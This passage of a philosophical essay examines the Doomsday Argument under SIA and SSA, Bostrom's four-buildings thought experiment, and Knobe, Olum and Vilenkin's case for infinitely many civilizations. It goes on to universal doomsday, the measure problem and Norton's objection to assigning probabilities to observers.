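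However, SIA makes an endless human line certain only for people who do not know their birth rank. For finite totals, the factor of N from existing cancels the factor of 1/N from having a particular rank. *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (Bartha and Hitchcock, 1999) reaches the same result and suggests that more complex cases may call for nonstandard probabilities. If we replace N with an infinite m, the factors still cancel, since m × 1/m is one. The same conclusion follows without infinite numbers, because a finite line that gets as far as us and an endless line each contain exactly one person with our rank. A supporter of SIA who knows her rank can therefore keep whatever probability she originally gave to an endless human future.

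This does not help with the presumptuous philosopher, whose rival theories disagree about how many observers the whole universe contains. Our rank among humans cannot settle that. Olum suggests giving larger universes smaller priors. To support this, he compares theories of such universes to a stranger's offer. If a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse, and you will probably also refuse if he promises ten million. Both refusals make sense only if your confidence in his promise falls at least in proportion as the sum rises.

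That reply is reasonable when the theories propose finite universes. For an infinite universe, it would require a prior of zero, which no evidence could raise. We would then be as certain that the universe is finite as the philosopher was that it is infinite.

### Could births go on for ever?

The prior for an endless human line should depend largely on physics. Dyson argued in 1979 that life might last for ever in a universe that kept expanding and cooling. Living things could think more and more slowly, hibernate for longer and longer, and so have infinitely many thoughts using finite energy. Astronomers later found that the expansion was accelerating, and in 2000 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that Dyson's proposal would not work if the acceleration continued. Distant sources of energy would move permanently out of reach, and space would keep a very low but constant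 temperature, below which living things could not cool themselves.

The question is not completely settled. In 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of millions of galaxies, reported hints that the force behind the acceleration may be weakening. If that force eventually disappeared, the lower limit on temperature would disappear too. Even then, Dyson's scheme would provide only endless thought. Endless births would also require people to keep making new humans from a limited stock of matter.

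An endless human line therefore deserves a low prior, though not one of zero. This limits how much it would help someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA if the Doomsday Argument broke down for infinite populations. Suppose she gives an endless line a probability of 5%, and decides that her birth rank tells her nothing about whether that 5% is too high or too low. The other 95% belongs to finite totals, and her birth rank has a likelihood of 1/N if the total is N people. If humanity does end, she still has the same reason to expect it to end early.

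## Infinitely many civilizations: Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin

That reason for expecting an early end assumes that humans on Earth are the only people who count. SSA treats each of us as a random member of all observers, but the likelihood 1/N is based on the members of just one civilization. If there are other civilizations, most observers may belong to them, and the calculation leaves them out. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom used a thought experiment set in four buildings to show why this matters.

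### The four buildings

Each of the four buildings has 100 floors. Three buildings are full, with one sleeping volunteer on every floor, while the fourth has one on each of its lowest three floors. The experimenter throws a four-sided die to pick a building and wakes everyone in it. If you wake up, Bostrom says, you should be 99% confident that your building is full, because 300 of the 303 volunteers are in full buildings. If you then find that you are on the second floor, your confidence should fall to 75%, because every building has one volunteer on that floor and three of the four buildings are full.

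Doomsday reasoning gives 8% instead. It starts from the 75% chance that the die picks a full building, then lowers it because a random occupant of a full building has a 1 in 100 chance of being on the second floor, compared with 1 in 3 in the other building.

Bostrom reports that Leslie accepted the 99% and the 75% only if the experimenter repeated the experiment many times. The volunteers who stay asleep stand for people who might have existed but never did, and Leslie held that such people cannot find themselves anywhere. After a single run, only one group has woken up, so there is no other group to compare it with, but after many runs people have woken up in both kinds of building, nearly all of them in full ones.

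Bostrom concluded that the inference depends on how many other people exist, not on how often the experiment is run. Suppose a thousand people already exist and a machine tosses a coin once, creating ten more people if it lands heads and one more if it lands tails. The new people make up about 1% of everyone after heads and 0.1% after tails. Learning that you are one of them therefore favours heads by nearly ten to one, even after a single toss.

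Outsiders weaken the Doomsday Argument in the same way. Suppose humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, with the same number of outsiders in both cases. The likelihood of your birth rank is then 1 divided by the number of humans and outsiders together. One other civilization of 200 trillion people cuts the factor favouring the short-lived fate from 1,000 to 2, and a hundred such civilizations cut it to 1.01. The ordinary argument can therefore fail in a finite universe.

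This counts against Brewer and colleagues' view that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference if the class is large enough. They can widen the class without losing the factor of 1/N because they treat humanity's share of the wider class as a separate unknown. But if the number of outsiders does not depend on our fate, a larger human population also means a larger human share, which almost completely offsets the factor of 1/N.

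Counting outsiders creates a problem for people who reject SIA. In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) imagines that we find traces of an extinct alien civilization. Two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one puts the alien population a trillion times higher than the other. Someone who regards herself as a random member of humans and aliens together must favour the smaller population by about a trillion to one, simply because she is human. That inference seems as presumptuous as the philosopher's use of SIA to settle the size of the universe.

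### Why an infinite universe guarantees outsiders

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) argue in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that there are infinitely many civilizations, including infinitely many exactly like ours.

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin begin with inflation, the theory that a high-energy state called false vacuum made the early universe expand extremely fast. In practically all versions of the theory, regions of false vacuum grow faster than they decay, so inflation always continues somewhere. Where it stops, it leaves an "island universe" like ours, which is infinite as measured from the inside.

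In quantum mechanics, two courses of events that are too similar interfere with each other and do not count as separate possibilities. A region of a given size therefore has only finitely many possible histories over a given time. An infinite island universe contains infinitely many such regions, and they develop independently, so with probability one every possible history occurs infinitely often. For example, among the planets that have been exactly like the Earth until today, there are some where humanity dies out within a century and others where it settles the galaxy.

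These duplicates make it much harder for a defender of the Doomsday Argument to exclude outsiders from the reference class than it would be in a universe with a few alien civilizations. Knobe and colleagues point out that the class must at least include everyone whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours, and those people belong to civilizations with every possible lifespan. An infinite universe is certain to contain such duplicates, though a large enough finite universe could contain them too.

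Let f(S) be the fraction of civilizations that are short-lived and f(L) the fraction that are long-lived. Before you take your birth rank into account, you are more likely to be in a long-lived civilization than f(L) alone would suggest, because long-lived civilizations have more people. The probability that yours is short-lived is

P(S) = N_S f(S) / [N_S f(S) + N_L f(L)].

If half of all civilizations are short-lived and R is 1,000, this comes to 1 in 1,001. Learning your birth rank multiplies the odds by 1,000 in favour of the short-lived fate, which brings the probability back to one half. In general,

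P(S | rank) = f(S).

Every civilization that gets as far as ours contains exactly one person with our birth rank, whether or not it ends soon afterwards. So if half of these civilizations are short-lived, half of the people with our rank live in short-lived ones.

The cancellation resembles the one SIA produces, but here the extra factor of N comes from counting people who actually exist. Leslie's objection to SIA therefore does not apply, and his view of the repeated experiment seems to commit him to the same result. Gerig reports that Leslie, in his 1996 book, and Olum, in his 2002 paper, both briefly considered a version with many worlds. Gerig likens this version to tossing a separate fair coin to decide each civilization's fate, and the chance of doom stays at one half.

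The cancellation depends on each civilization having its own early members. Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, examines the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which all possible outcomes of a quantum event occur. On the usual version, worlds share a past and then split. If each world split in two every second, there would be 2ⁿ branches after n seconds, more than the sum of all the earlier numbers. Later people would vastly outnumber earlier ones, and doomsday reasoning would imply that the end was almost immediate. If the worlds are separate from the start, as Knobe and colleagues' distant regions are, this extra shift toward an early end disappears. Wilson rejects the conclusion even for splitting worlds, because the standard accounts of probability in many-worlds theory do not give every branch equal weight.

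### Universal doomsday

The equation P(S | rank) = f(S) is reassuring only if f(S) is low, and we do not know its value. If long-lived civilizations were common, nearly everyone would live in one, and most of those people would have far higher birth ranks than ours. Our early rank is therefore evidence that long-lived civilizations are rare. Knobe and colleagues call this conclusion universal doomsday. It also lowers our own chance of a long future, because that chance is the same as for other civilizations that have got this far.

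This argument requires a wider reference class than the cancellation does. If the class contained only exact duplicates of you, everyone in it would have your birth rank whatever the value of f(S), so you could learn nothing from your rank about how common long-lived civilizations are.

Universal doomsday changes which dangers we should worry about. In Knobe and colleagues' example, our birth rank gives us no reason to think that a particular asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, because its orbit has no bearing on what happens in other solar systems. But our rank does make it more likely that planetary systems like ours usually form with many more asteroids than we thought, which would put civilizations everywhere in greater danger. The same applies to the particle accelerator accident that Leslie feared, if the laws of physics that would make it possible are the same everywhere.

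Knobe and colleagues credit the reasoning behind universal doomsday to Carter's unpublished work and to page 231 of Leslie's *The End of the World*. A review in Times Higher Education quotes the book's supposition that "many thousand intelligent races" were more or less bound to evolve. Leslie used it to ask whether we should expect to be in the very earliest race, which concerns when civilizations appear rather than how long they last. He came closer to universal doomsday in *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), where he suggested that many races had evolved before us and soon destroyed themselves. But his evidence was that we see no sign of aliens. He presented the birth-rank argument as similar reasoning and applied it only to humans.

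### How bad are the odds?

In 2006 Knobe and colleagues concluded that almost all civilizations would be short-lived unless we had previously thought long-lived ones much more likely. Gerig accepts that the argument can lead to this conclusion, but objects that Knobe and colleagues put f(S), the fraction of civilizations that are short-lived, into Bayes' rule as though it were the prior probability of a hypothesis. If we already knew that half of all civilizations were short-lived, their formula would raise that fraction to 99.9% when R is 1,000, but learning a birth rank cannot change a known fraction. Gerig instead assigns probabilities to different theories about the fraction and updates those.

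Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work this out. If f_L is the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, the proportion of all people who are among the first N_S members of their civilization is

1 / [1 + f_L(R − 1)].

This is the likelihood of being as early as we are. The formula is the same as the earlier one for a single species with an unknown chance x of dying out early, except that f_L replaces 1 − x. The shift is therefore the same size in an infinite universe as it was in that case.

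If every value of f_L is equally likely at first and R is a million, the universal version of the argument lowers humanity's chance of a long future from 50% to about 7%. In the single-species version, the chance fell to one in a million. The universal version lowers it less because a wide range of fractions remains plausible. After the update, f_L is about equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges between one in a million and one, and humanity has a good chance of a long future only if f_L is in the highest range.

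Civilizations probably face more than one serious threat. The table applies Gerig and colleagues' formula to several independent threats, with R still at a million. For each threat, the fraction of civilizations that survive it is at first equally likely to be anything from zero to one.

| Number of threats | Chance of a long future before using birth rank | After universal doomsday | After the ordinary argument |
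|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 1 in 3 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% | 1 in 7 million |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% | 1 in 31 million |

The number of threats may also be uncertain. Suppose half of all civilizations survive each threat and we expect about three threats on average. If the probability of facing many more than that falls off as steeply as a bell curve, taking our birth rank into account reduces humanity's chance of a long future from about 40% to 2%. Suppose instead that each number of threats is only a quarter less likely than the number before it. The chance again starts at 40% (the paper prints 80%, but its own formula gives 40%), and with R at a billion it falls to about four in a million. Each extra threat halves the number of surviving civilizations but lowers the prior probability by only a quarter, so the update strongly favours there being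 many threats.

The ordinary result holds in full if all civilizations share one fate, because f_L can then only be zero or one, and the existence of other civilizations makes no difference. Gerig's 2012 paper used these two theories to illustrate the correction, which is why its conclusion was so bleak. The assumption of a shared fate seems extreme, since lucky or careful civilizations would probably survive even a danger built into the laws of physics.

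SIA would also cancel universal doomsday, by favouring universes in which long-lived civilizations are common. Knobe and colleagues set SIA aside, and Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin say they disagree about it. In the 2012 paper, Gerig tried to avoid the objection by arguing that there are only finitely many possible people, and that a large enough universe will contain all of them at least once. You would then be almost certain to exist whether or not civilizations were long-lived, so your existence would be evidence for neither. This does not answer SIA as Olum understands it, because SIA still favours universes with more observers even when every possible person exists in them.

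### Fractions of an infinite number

If there are infinitely many short-lived civilizations and infinitely many long-lived ones, we cannot find f(S) by dividing one number by the other. The fraction we get also depends on the order in which we count them. If we list one short-lived civilization, then one long-lived, and so on forever, half are short-lived. If we list two short-lived civilizations for every long-lived one, two-thirds are. Both lists can go on forever and include every civilization. Cosmologists call the task of choosing a rule for such cases the measure problem.

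Knobe and colleagues calculate the fraction within a sphere and let the sphere grow. They say the fraction approaches a limit that is the same wherever the sphere is centred. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) describes a related practice in physics, comparing numbers of observers per unit volume. This seems reasonable within one island universe, where large-scale conditions are much the same everywhere. Gerig and colleagues assume that the universe is finite or that someone has solved the problem.

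A rule like this is necessary because almost anything possible happens somewhere in an infinite universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) considers civilizations that spread until they fill most of space. However much of an infinite universe they filled, there would still be voids, and we could be living in one. To learn anything from living in a void, we would have to know what fraction of observers do.

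Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that we should not assign probabilities here, because probabilities cannot distinguish a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it. If we know nothing about which observer we are, SSA assigns each possibility a tiny probability. Adding up the probabilities for everyone in large civilizations then makes it almost certain that we belong to one. Norton thinks this turns ignorance into confidence. The ace of hearts has a probability of 1 in 52 only if someone shuffles the deck and deals a card, and no similar random process determined which observers in the universe we are.

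If Norton is right, the ordinary argument, the universal argument and the calculation that cancels the ordinary argument all fail. But his objection seems too strict for finite cases. If all of Bostrom's hundred prisoners bet that their cells are blue, ninety will win, whether or not anyone assigned the cells at random. The objection is stronger in an infinite universe, where the fraction of winners depends on the rule for counting them.

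### Civilizations that never end

The growing sphere avoids the problem with an endless human line, where only one person has our birth rank and so makes up a zero share of the total. In a universe with infinitely many finite civilizations, infinitely many people have our rank. If the average civilization has ten trillion members, for example, people with our rank make up one in ten trillion of all people.

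This works only if the average is finite, as Gerig and colleagues assume in their general formula. If even one civilization in a billion never ended, the average population would be infinite and the likelihood of being as early as we are would again be zero or undefined. The average would also be infinite if every civilization were finite but their sizes followed the distribution n/N² from Gott's version of the argument. Then, as with the argument against an endless human line, our birth rank would either rule out such a universe completely or be no evidence about it.

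The failure of the ordinary argument does not depend on the average. Suppose that half of all civilizations are short-lived and the other half never end. Each contains one person with a birth rank of 60 billion, so half of the people with that rank are followed by infinitely many others. The fraction is still one half if we count only people born before some distant date, however late we set it. Someone who knew this about the universe could learn her birth rank and still give humanity a 50% chance of never ending.
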